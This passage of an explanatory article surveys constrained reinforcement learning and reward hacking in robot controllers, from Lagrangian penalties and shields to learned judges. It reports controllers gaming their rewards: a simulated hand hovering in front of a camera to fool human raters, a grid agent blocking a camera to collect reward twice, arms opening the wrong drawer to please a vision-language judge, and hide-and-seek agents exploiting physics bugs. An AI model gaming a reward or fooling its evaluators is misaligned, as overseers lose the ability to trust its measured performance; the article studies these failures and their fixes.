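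The penalty fails here because it applies to every unit of cost, including the unit the budget allows. If the designer penalised only the amount by which the expected cost exceeds 1, any weight above 1.2 would make the right mixture the best policy. But if the designer squares the excess and multiplies it by a weight $w$, the best policy exceeds the budget by $0.6/w$, so its expected cost is 1.6 with a weight of 1 and 1.06 with a weight of 10. *CSPO* (2026) states that, in general, smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity, while some penalties with a sharp corner can match it at a finite weight. Large weights also make training noisier and can make the controller overcautious.

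### Letting training set the weight

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. It maximises

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

over policies, and after each round of training it updates the weight $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises while the controller is over budget and falls while it is under. $K$ sets how fast.

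For the delivery robot, suppose $K$ is 0.1, $\lambda$ starts at 1.15, and training finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$ before each update. The risky policy is best at first. It is 4 over budget, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.55. The safe policy is then best. It is 1 under budget, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.1 per update until it is back at 1.15 and the cycle repeats. Four of every five controllers are safe, so the average over the cycle is exactly the right mixture. But each controller is either always risky or always safe, so a designer who stops training and keeps the latest one does not get the mixture.

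Real training is more gradual, but it oscillates too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw the cost swing around its limit, or overshoot it and settle slowly, in most of their tasks. The tasks came from Safety Gym, a benchmark that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. Its simulated robots, which range from a simple point to a four-legged "Doggo" with 12 joints, earn reward for reaching a series of goals in an arena. Hazards lie in random places, often on the way to the goal. Touching one adds to the cost but need not slow the robot down, so the fastest route often has a high cost.

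An earlier method, constrained policy optimization (Achiam and colleagues, 2017), restricts each update with the aim of keeping every intermediate controller close to the limit. It needs a slow search at each step, and Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better in a comparison by Ray and colleagues.

Stooke and colleagues traced the oscillation to the update rule. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, and it peaks just as the cost gets back down to it. The excessive weight then pushes the cost well below the limit, the multiplier drains away, and the cost climbs again. Engineers know this behaviour from controllers that respond only to accumulated error, and they usually cure it with the PID method, which adds two further terms. Stooke and colleagues did the same for the multiplier:

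$$\lambda = \max(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess over the budget, $I$ is the running total of past excesses, and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, counted as zero if the cost fell. The $\Delta$ term raises the weight as soon as a violation begins and stops raising it when the violation ends. The $\partial$ term raises the weight while the cost is still rising towards the limit.

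When the Doggo had to press buttons, the $\Delta$ term damped the oscillations at four different cost limits. A faster ordinary update also removed them, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return. With the $\Delta$ term, the return stayed high over a wide range of settings.

The size of the reward also matters. If the delivery robot's rewards were ten times larger, the weight at which it switches policy would rise from 1.2 to 12, and an update tuned for the old rewards would take far longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Training then went almost identically when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

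Other researchers had less success with the PID version. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after extensive tuning. On one simulated-arm task, none of the Lagrangian methods converged. The paper presents a rival method, but its results still suggest that the extra terms do not help everywhere.

### What an average hides

The delivery robot's best policy keeps to its budget on average but still takes the full risk in one episode out of five. If the cost stands for wear on a gearbox, this is harmless, because wear adds up across episodes. If it stands for injuries, the safe episodes do nothing to protect the people in the yard during a risky one. A limit of 1 on every episode would rule out the risky route and reduce the return from 5.2 to 4.

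*Saute RL* puts such a limit on each episode. It adds the remaining budget to the state, so the controller can see how much cost it may still incur. The paper compares it with methods that limit an average, on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal:

| Method | Task score | Mean cost | Exceeded in 10 percent of episodes | Exceeded in 1 percent of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
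| Lagrangian, average cost | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian, average cost | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian, average of the worst episodes | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The PID version lowered the mean cost, but its rare bad episodes were the worst of any method. These figures come from training runs, not tests of finished controllers, so they include mistakes made while learning. Sauté had the lowest cost, but its task score was about 5 percent lower. It also had some high-cost episodes. If at most one episode in a hundred had any cost and the mean was 0.22, the average cost of those episodes must have been at least 22.

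Some tasks cannot be done without occasional cost. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues that also tracks accumulated cost but subtracts a penalty only after an episode exceeds its cost budget, which is meant to allow softer limits. The reward then drops sharply when the budget runs out, and the network that estimates returns has to learn that drop.

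### The case for constraints, and replies to it

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. As part of their case, they consider minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. But every penalty weight on $\sin x$ leads to one end of the range or the other, so the result either breaks the limit or is needlessly far inside it.

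This argument is weaker for controllers than for most other networks. A controller that is allowed to randomise can mix any two policies, so its best trade-offs between expected return and expected cost form a curve without dents. Some penalty weight therefore always makes the right policy one of the highest-scoring policies, though it may only tie with others, as it did for the delivery robot at 1.2. However, a neural network that produces one smooth style of movement may not be able to mix two very different styles.

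Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints take less work to tune than penalties. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as the update speed in the Lagrangian method, 15 worked. The Lagrangian classifier was 84 percent accurate at the limit, compared with 74 percent for the penalised classifier that came closest to the limit. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good penalty weight.

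They also think that penalties weaken accountability. Anyone can see when a team relaxes a stated limit from 1 to 2, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning, even though it may have the same effect.

Ramirez and colleagues also answer several objections. They agree that a penalty suits a preference with no natural threshold, such as "smoother is better", and that constrained training can oscillate or diverge. In their own $\cos x$ example, the plain Lagrangian update does not converge without damping of the kind Stooke and colleagues proposed. They reply that this calls for better methods, since a penalty only moves the difficulty to choosing a weight. To the objection that a network may keep to a limit in training and break it in use, they answer that a penalised network may do the same. This is true, but it does not solve the problem for a robot moved from simulation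 to real use.

### Eleven limits for walking robots

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues tested whether constraints make rewards easier to design for legged robots. Earlier controllers for these robots often used ten or more reward terms. Kim and colleagues kept three, for following a commanded velocity, keeping torque low and keeping actions smooth, and turned everything else into 11 constraints. Six limited how often something could happen, such as a joint leaving its safe range or the body touching the ground. The other five limited averages, such as a foot's average sliding speed while on the ground.

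They avoided Lagrange multipliers, which they considered unstable. Instead they added a term to the objective for each constraint,

$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big),$$

which hardly changes while the cost is far below its limit $d$ and plunges as the cost approaches it. It works like a penalty weight that grows as the margin shrinks. With $t = 100$, the effective weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.1, and 10 at a margin of 0.001. The logarithm does not exist once the limit is broken, and an untrained robot breaks most of its limits. So Kim and colleagues set each limit just above the robot's current cost and tightened it as the robot improved.

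They trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. The only reward weight they had to change between robots was the one for torque. They also adapted some limits to each robot's size, such as how high it should lift its feet. Two of the robots then walked outdoors on slopes, stairs and leaves. In about 25 minutes of data from one of them, the measured costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025.

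An appendix compares how much work penalties and constraints take. A robot trained only to move forward with little torque scraped its body on the ground, slid its feet and did not trot. Fixing this with penalties took nine rounds of training. The body-contact penalty, for instance, needed a weight of 10,000 after 1 and 100 had failed, and a slip penalty of the same size then spoiled the walking. Constraints took three rounds, one for each fault, and the final robot walked slightly better. The inventors of the constraint method ran this demonstration, and luckier first guesses at the penalty weights would have reduced the nine rounds. Still, constraints plausibly take fewer rounds because a designer can guess that a foot should slide at less than 0.1 metres per second, but has no way to guess a penalty weight of 10,000.

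Constraints still required some tuning. When Kim and colleagues made the logarithmic term ten times steeper, so that it acted only very close to the limit, the robot's unwanted bobbing and tilting reached 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. When they made it ten times gentler, the robot stayed far inside every limit but followed commands less well.

### Cutting off future reward

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) use a simpler method in *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations". Designers already end an episode when a robot falls, so the robot loses all the reward it would have gone on to earn. CaT applies a graded version of this rule to every constraint. At each step it computes a termination probability $\delta$, which is zero if the robot stays within all its limits and grows with the size of the worst violation. The training program then multiplies the present reward and all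 later rewards by $1 - \delta$. The simulated robot carries on, so it can learn to recover.

The loss can be large even if $\delta$ is small. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.99. By the paper's formula, its return is 99 if it never breaks a limit and about 16 if it breaks one at every step with $\delta = 0.05$. Breaking the limit at every step would therefore have to earn more than six times as much reward per step to be worthwhile. This ratio stays the same if the designer multiplies all the rewards by ten, whereas a fixed penalty would shrink relative to the rewards. But a large enough loophole in the reward could still make breaking the limit worthwhile.

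Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 limits. For collisions and hard footfalls, the largest violations ended all future reward. For the others, the maximum $\delta$ rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation they found:

| Method | Total reward | Time with a joint over its torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| All limits strict from the start | 0 | – |
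| Termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, a penalty on the excess | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

The strict versions learned nothing, because an untrained robot flails, breaks one of its 60 limits almost at once and loses all its reward. Since this happens whatever else it does, it gets no signal about which movements were better. The real Solo-12, trained with the gradual version, climbed stairs and a high platform, though it relied on external cameras to locate it on a known course.

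The method assumes that rewards are never negative. If a robot mostly collects penalties, cutting off its future rewards raises its expected total, so it could learn to break limits on purpose. Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, point out a related flaw. Many designers combine CaT with ordinary penalties, for example on power. During a violation, the program scales down the whole reward, including those penalties, just when the robot is straining hardest. At $\delta = 0.5$ a power penalty of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4, and at $\delta = 1$ it falls to zero.

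Their remedy turns each penalty into a bounded positive reward, such as a bonus for using little power, and violations reduce that reward. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to reach for targets under lunar gravity. It placed its hand within 3.2 cm of the target on average and never broke a hard limit. It also spent as little as a tenth as much time outside its soft limits as a robot trained without constraints. The method has not yet been tested on a real robot.

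### The humanoid that slid on its hips

Termination rules often act as constraints, even when nobody calls them that. The standard simulated humanoid must move forward as fast as it can, and many versions of the task end the episode if its torso drops too low. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a version with a threshold of 0.8. *Learning Bipedal Walking On Planned Footsteps For Humanoid Robots* (2022) sets the threshold at 60 cm above the lowest foot contact, and notes that such conditions strongly affect what a robot learns.

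The main reason designers end an episode when a robot falls is to help training. Otherwise, a robot might walk well for ten seconds, then fall and thrash about for the rest of the episode, and the penalties for thrashing would count against the good steps that came before. Ending the episode at the fall prevents this and saves computing time.

Dharna and colleagues recount that Batra and colleagues removed the height rule in work published in 2024. Batra's team was looking for many different gaits, which they classified by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. They assumed that a share of zero for both feet was impossible. Without the rule, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground. An evolutionary method had earlier produced similar behaviour in a six-legged robot,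 which flipped onto its back to move without using its feet.

So the reward for moving forward did not require walking. The height rule had prevented sliding, but it looked like a convenience, and someone could have deleted it to simplify the code. The case does not show that sliding earns more reward than walking, because Batra and colleagues' algorithm, PPGA, deliberately collects unusual behaviours. A controller trained only for speed might have learned to walk even without the rule.

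### Harms that nobody listed

A constraint limits only what it measures. In Kim and colleagues' demonstration, the limit on body contact stopped the robot from scraping along the ground, but its feet then slid at 1.44 metres per second, up from 1.10. Sliding had no limit yet, and Kim and colleagues added one when they noticed the problem. On a task with less visible side effects, a similar problem could easily go unnoticed.

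The cost that a constraint limits can be a bad proxy, just as a reward can. A limit on average lift, for example, would not have stopped the jets that kept the sideways force on a cylinder swinging. Even a well-chosen cost can be exploited if the limit is loose. Kim and colleagues allowed body contact on 2.5 percent of steps, so a robot could lie on its belly for 1.5 seconds of every minute and still comply. Their trained robots made contact on 0.8 percent of steps or fewer, but the constraint did not require this.

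*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further and defines the whole task through constraints, with no reward function, so that training sets the weight of each one. A controller gains nothing by going beyond a limit it has met, so it has no incentive to accumulate reward endlessly. However, the constraints must then describe all of the desired behaviour. A humanoid could satisfy "move forward at 1 metre per second" by sliding instead of walking.

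### Overriding unsafe actions

The methods so far change what the controller learns. A shield instead checks each action before the robot carries it out, and hands control to a backup controller if the action looks too risky. RECREG, a shield by Goodall and Belardinelli, estimates the chance that the robot will ever break the safety rule if it takes the proposed action and the backup controls it from then on. It allows the action only if this chance is below a threshold.

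The designer chooses a total risk for the episode, say 1 percent, and divides it among the steps. If the backup can stay within that risk from every starting state, and if the shield estimates the risks correctly, the whole system stays within it. This holds however badly the main controller behaves, even if it has learned to exploit its reward, because the shield keeps it out of situations from which the backup cannot recover reliably enough. Goodall and Belardinelli contrast this guarantee with limits on expected cost, which give no such assurance about individual actions.

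How much the shield has to know depends on the version. In the "exact" version, the designer supplies the probability of every outcome of every action, and the guarantee holds from the first step of training. The "model-based" version estimates these probabilities by counting what happens, so its guarantee begins only after enough visits to every combination of state and action. The required number grows roughly as

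$$\left(\frac{H}{\epsilon}\right)^2 |S|,$$

where $H$ is how many steps ahead the shield must look, $\epsilon$ is the accuracy it needs, and $|S|$ is the number of states. For 225 states, 10 steps and an accuracy of 0.01, this comes to 225 million visits to each combination, before constants and a logarithmic factor. The "model-free" version learns the risk directly from experience, and the proof covers only what it converges to in the end. All three assume that a dangerous action reveals itself within a fixed number of steps, as when a car that brakes too late soon hits something.

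In practice the shields did better than one would expect from such numbers. On small grid and control tasks, the versions that had to learn the risks usually reached the required safety level and fell short mostly in the larger environments. The exact version earned more than ProbShield, an earlier shield with the same knowledge, on all four tasks where Goodall and Belardinelli compared them. On a simplified Pac-Man that required 99 percent safety, the exact version scored 0.995 with 99.7 percent safety, while ProbShield scored 0.966 with 99.3 percent.

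Checking every step can lower the reward. Suppose that the delivery robot's risky route always breaks the safety rule, and that its owners accept a violation in one episode out of five. They would prefer the mixture of routes that gives an average reward of 5.2. But each time the robot proposes the risky route, the chance of a violation is 1, so the shield blocks it, and the robot's reward is 4.

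For tasks with too many states to count, Goodall and Belardinelli use a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and run it forward to estimate the risk. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of those predictions. They tested this on Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. Averaged over five runs, RECREG scored higher than the other methods while keeping violations low.

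One of the Seaquest rules required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A deadline like this turns a requirement to make progress into a safety rule, which a shield can enforce. A rule that a racing boat must pass its next checkpoint within 30 seconds would have prevented it from circling in the lagoon, but someone would have had to foresee the need for that rule.

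## The robot hand that fooled its judges, and rewards learned from people or models

A constraint helps only against a harm somebody has foreseen. People can often recognise bad behaviour they would never have thought to forbid, and Krakovna and colleagues note that judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it. Designers can therefore ask people to judge a controller's behaviour, train a model to predict their judgements, and use the model's predictions as the reward.

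### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed a version of this method that needs little human time. Three processes run at once. A standard training program adjusts the controller to maximise the reward that the reward model predicts. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the controller's behaviour and marks which clip is better, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared. A third process keeps refitting the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

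The reward model gives a number to each step. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the sums of these numbers over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}.$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 3 for the first clip and 2 for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 73 percent. If the person picks the second, the fitting program raises the predicted rewards in that clip and lowers them in the other. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious pairs, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a tenth of the answers are random. The predicted probability of either choice then never falls below 5 percent, which limits how much one mistake can distort the model.

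On eight simulated robot tasks, controllers trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as controllers trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons per game. In the driving game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, the controller never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

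The researchers also used the method to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. When they spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick instead, the backflip was less elegant.

Christiano and colleagues had to change the robot tasks in two ways. They replaced the rules that end an episode when the robot falls, because these rules reveal part of the task. They also removed the penalty on large torques, because a person watching a video can't see torque. Training therefore doesn't penalize a controller for straining its motors unless the strain is visible in the clips.

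### The hand in front of the ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead learned to block the camera's view of the object, which made it look as if it had taken hold. People approved of these clips, and training reinforced the behaviour. The case appears only in the post, though later accounts often attribute it to the paper. The post gives no figures for how often it happened.

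Dharna and colleagues stress that people watched from a single perspective. A flat picture shows the hand's horizontal and vertical position but gives only weak clues to its distance. If the ball is a metre from the camera and the hand stops 10 centimetres closer to the camera, the hand looks about 11 percent larger than it would at the ball, which a person comparing short clips could easily miss. Hovering is also much easier to learn than grasping, since the hand can be at many distances and the fingers need not close on anything.

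*AI Deception* (2023), a survey, lists the case as an example of deception but notes that it arose without the system being explicitly aware of the human evaluator. A hand that moves at random will sometimes pass between the camera and the ball. People prefer those clips to ones where the hand appears far from the ball, so the reward model learns to give high scores to hand positions along that line of sight. The controller then moves the hand there more often. It does not need to represent a camera, a person or a false belief to do this. In the original paper's robot tasks, only the person watched video, while the controller and the reward model used measurements of the robot's body.

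The camera is therefore part of the reward function. The person judges a picture of the state, so two states that look the same get the same reward on average, however different they are. Moving the camera changes which states look the same, and so changes what the controller learns. OpenAI's team fixed the problem by changing the picture, adding thick white lines to the scene that made it easy for people to judge depth.

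A controller can exploit a camera even when the camera doesn't supply the reward. *MONA* (2025) describes a grid game in which a controller gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the controller first blocks the camera by pushing a box into its line of sight, it can collect the reward more than once. Without discounting, blocking the camera to collect a second reward increases the total if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps.

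### Models that judge robots

Robots now often learn from judges that are models. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 "verifiers", its term for anything that scores a robot's behaviour, including people and hand-written rules. Many of the learned verifiers are vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Some are trained further on robot data. Robometer, for example, learned from labelled progress in each frame and from comparisons between whole runs. Others are general-purpose models used without further training. GVL, for example, shuffles the frames of a video and asks such a model how complete the task is in each one, so that the model can't simply assume that later frames show more progress.

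Another group of verifiers uses quantities that the robot's own controller or predictive model already computes, such as how familiar an action is. These take almost no extra computation, but a failure can look familiar too. Wan and colleagues conclude that the easier a verdict is to obtain and the more often it is given, the less information a high score provides about the task.

Even strong models make basic mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. It gave full marks to a robot that was meant to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel.

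In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using a vision-language model to classify each attempt as a success or failure. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often labelled an attempt successful too early, for instance when the arm had only picked up the nut.

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, leaves the judge alone and rewrites its instructions. A second model proposes new wording, and the program tests it on clips from a few expert demonstrations, keeping any wording that scores better. In a task of moving a can, this had the following effect on the demonstration clips:

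| Instruction | Unfinished attempts accepted | Finished attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.1% | 100% |
| Rewritten | 0% | 68.8% |

With the rewritten instruction, almost a third of real successes earn no reward, a tradeoff Gumbsch and colleagues accepted deliberately. A controller that is rewarded for 69 percent of its successes and none of its failures still does best by succeeding. Rewarding a failure is more dangerous, because a controller that finds such an error can repeat it in every episode. On a real robot learning to put a lid on a pot, success after about 100 episodes was 20 percent higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original.

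The 0 percent, though, was measured on the same clips the program used to choose the wording. The unfinished attempts among them were the early parts of successful demonstrations, so they include none of the odd failures a controller might discover on its own.

Wan and colleagues found little research on how that kind of search affects robot judges. Most evidence that a reward model is robust comes from its own developers, and no shared test compares how easily controllers can exploit different judges.

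### The wrong drawer

A more direct measurement came a few months after their search for papers ended. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer's predicted probability of success as the reward. They used the simulator's exact records to count successes and also "wrong-object failures", in which the arm opened the upper drawer instead. For comparison, they trained other controllers with RoboReward-8B, a second learned judge, and with the simulator's own measure of task completion. They then ran some of the controllers on a real robot, with 120 trials for each row:

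| Reward in training | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting controller) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Both learned judges made the arm better at the task but also more likely to open the wrong drawer. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

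Whether training with Robometer made the controller better depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. In simulation, successes rose by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9, both replacing failures in which the arm achieved little. The controller improved if opening the wrong drawer is no worse than fumbling, but the two changes roughly cancel if the extra harm is about as large as the benefit of a success. The simulator's measure gave a better result in either case.

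Luo and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula for training that keeps a controller close to its starting behaviour. In the best such controller, the frequency of each behaviour is its starting frequency multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that all the frequencies add up to 1. Here $r$ is the behaviour's score, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. When training is weak, a kind of behaviour becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all the controller's attempts.

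At the start, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If each attempt gets the average score for its kind and $\beta$ is 0.5, the formula predicts that successes rise from 17 to 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent, close to what happened. For wrong-drawer failures to become more common, Robometer only had to score them well above the other failures, even if it scored successes higher.

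In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube nearby. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one particular position, whichever cube was there. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20 to 69 percent. When Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, the share fell from 18 percent to zero.

They had predicted both results by scoring the starting controller's attempts before any training. They propose doing this routinely, by sorting a few hundred attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, then checking whether the wrong-object failures outscore the attempts they would replace. The check was right in all nine of their studies, seven of which they predicted in advance. It works only if someone has thought of the type of failure and the starting controller already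 produces it sometimes.

### Why an accurate judge can still mislead

Robometer looked accurate on the starting controller's attempts. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85 percent of the time. But most failures were fumbles, which are easy to tell from successes. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 54 percent, barely better than tossing a coin. Wrong-drawer failures made up only about 17 percent of all failures, so the overall figure was

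$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85.$$

An average can be even more misleading when the controller moves towards behaviour that was rare or absent in the judge's data. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fluri and colleagues for the theoretical result that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high regret. Regret is the gap between the best achievable true return and the trained controller's true return.

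An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge's test data contain 10,000 clips of a robot hand, made up of 8,999 fumbles, 1,000 real grasps and one clip of the hand hovering in front of the ball. The true reward is 1 for a grasp and 0 for anything else. The judge scores fumbles at 0, grasps at 0.99 and the hovering clip at 1. Its average error is (1,000 × 0.01 + 1)/10,000, or about 0.001. But the controller that maximises this judge's score always hovers, so its true return is 0.

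The judge can rank hovering above grasping only if its errors add up to at least 1 over the 10,000 clips, so an average error below 0.0001 would prevent this. The rarer the hovering clips are, the smaller the error has to be. If the data contains no hovering clips, even perfect accuracy on that data gives no protection.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly about language models, argues that strong optimisation tends to push policies into such thinly covered regions. Opening the wrong drawer is a less extreme case, since the starting controller already did so in 14 percent of attempts. A test that included enough of those attempts, with their results reported separately, would have revealed the fault.

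### Fresh comparisons, more judges and more cameras

One way to make a reward model cover new behaviour is to keep asking people to compare clips during training. Christiano and colleagues tested the alternative by collecting all their comparisons at the start. In the table-tennis game Pong, the controller sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long, repetitive rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips. If people are still comparing clips when such rallies appear, they can mark them down.

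The resulting reward model can still fail when it is reused to train a new controller from scratch, as McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They point out that researchers mostly test a learned reward on the controller that trained alongside it. A new controller may try things that the first one never did, with nobody there to correct the scores.

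New human comparisons can't correct the judge's own mistakes, only a reward model that disagrees with the judge. OpenAI collected comparisons throughout training, but the hand still learned to hover because the people judging it couldn't see depth and kept approving.

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) reports that choosing and combining several scoring functions can reduce reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models, but all three learned from the same people's answers, so averaging could not remove a mistake those people shared. Robometer and RoboReward-8B are separate models, but both scored failures involving the wrong drawer about the same as successes.

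This weakness also affects a test that Wan and colleagues propose. They suggest having a panel of judges not used in training score the controller before and after training, then dividing the panel's gain by the training judge's. If the training judge's average score rises by 0.4 and the panel's by 0.1, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests that most of the improvement is not real.

Luo and colleagues' results provide a rough test of a panel with one judge, Robometer. Controllers trained with RoboReward-8B gained 0.057 on Robometer, which they had never trained against, and controllers trained on the simulator's measure gained a similar 0.062. Yet the first group opened the wrong drawer in 26 percent of attempts, compared with 16 percent for the second. A larger and more varied panel might separate the two groups, but only if some of its judges can distinguish between the drawers.

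A second camera at the side would probably have exposed the hovering hand by showing the gap between hand and ball. OpenAI does not report trying one. Another option is to give no credit for anything the judge can't confirm. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot videos generated by a learned simulator. It would work on the hand only if the judge recognised that the point of contact was hidden.

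When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. More cameras would do little to fix this error, because the drawers were already in plain view.

They instead changed the frames that Robometer scored. After each attempt, the simulator put every object that the instruction did not name back in its original place and redrew the frames. An arm that had opened only the wrong drawer now appeared to have opened nothing. Wrong-drawer failures stayed close to their starting level, and success rose as much as it did with the simulator's own measure. In the stacking task, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed on the drawers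 because successful attempts often nudged the neighbouring ones. Redrawing the frames requires a simulator, but the benefit carried over to the real robot. Controllers trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of real trials, compared with 24.2 percent for those trained on the original frames.

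## Hide-and-seek players that broke the simulator, and repairing the environment

A controller can also exploit a fault in its environment, even when the reward measures what the designers want. The environment includes the physics engine, the edges of the map and any other software running alongside. The best-known example comes from a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI researchers built in MuJoCo, the simulator in which the humanoid vibrated across the floor.

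Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The players could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody earned a reward. On each later step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Touching objects earned nothing, so the reward closely matched the aim of the game.

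In the first versions of the environment, the floor had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. In OpenAI's own list of exploits, which the technology site Packt Hub reproduced, the hiders ran away with a box rather than a wall, and did so only "in rare cases".

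The researchers added walls around the arena and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies on every step, a hider that runs away and stays hidden scores 1 − 10 = −9 per step, worse than the −1 for being seen inside. A single penalty of 10 would not have been enough to deter running away, because staying hidden for all 144 scoring steps scores 288 more than being seen throughout.

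With the boundary in place, the two teams trained against each other for hundreds of millions of episodes. After about 25 million, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before building anything. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage.

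The hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner at the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Simulators only approximate contact between solid bodies. Ha and colleagues explain in their survey of walking robots that some early simulators treated surfaces as springs, so bodies sank into each other. If a wall pushes back with 10,000 newtons per metre of overlap, a push of 500 newtons drives a ramp 5 cm into it. Stiffer springs reduce the overlap but need smaller time steps, which slow the simulation. The hide-and-seek environment used MuJoCo, which has a newer contact model, but ramps could still pass through the walls.

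### Surfing on boxes

After 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp at the edge of the arena, step onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter.

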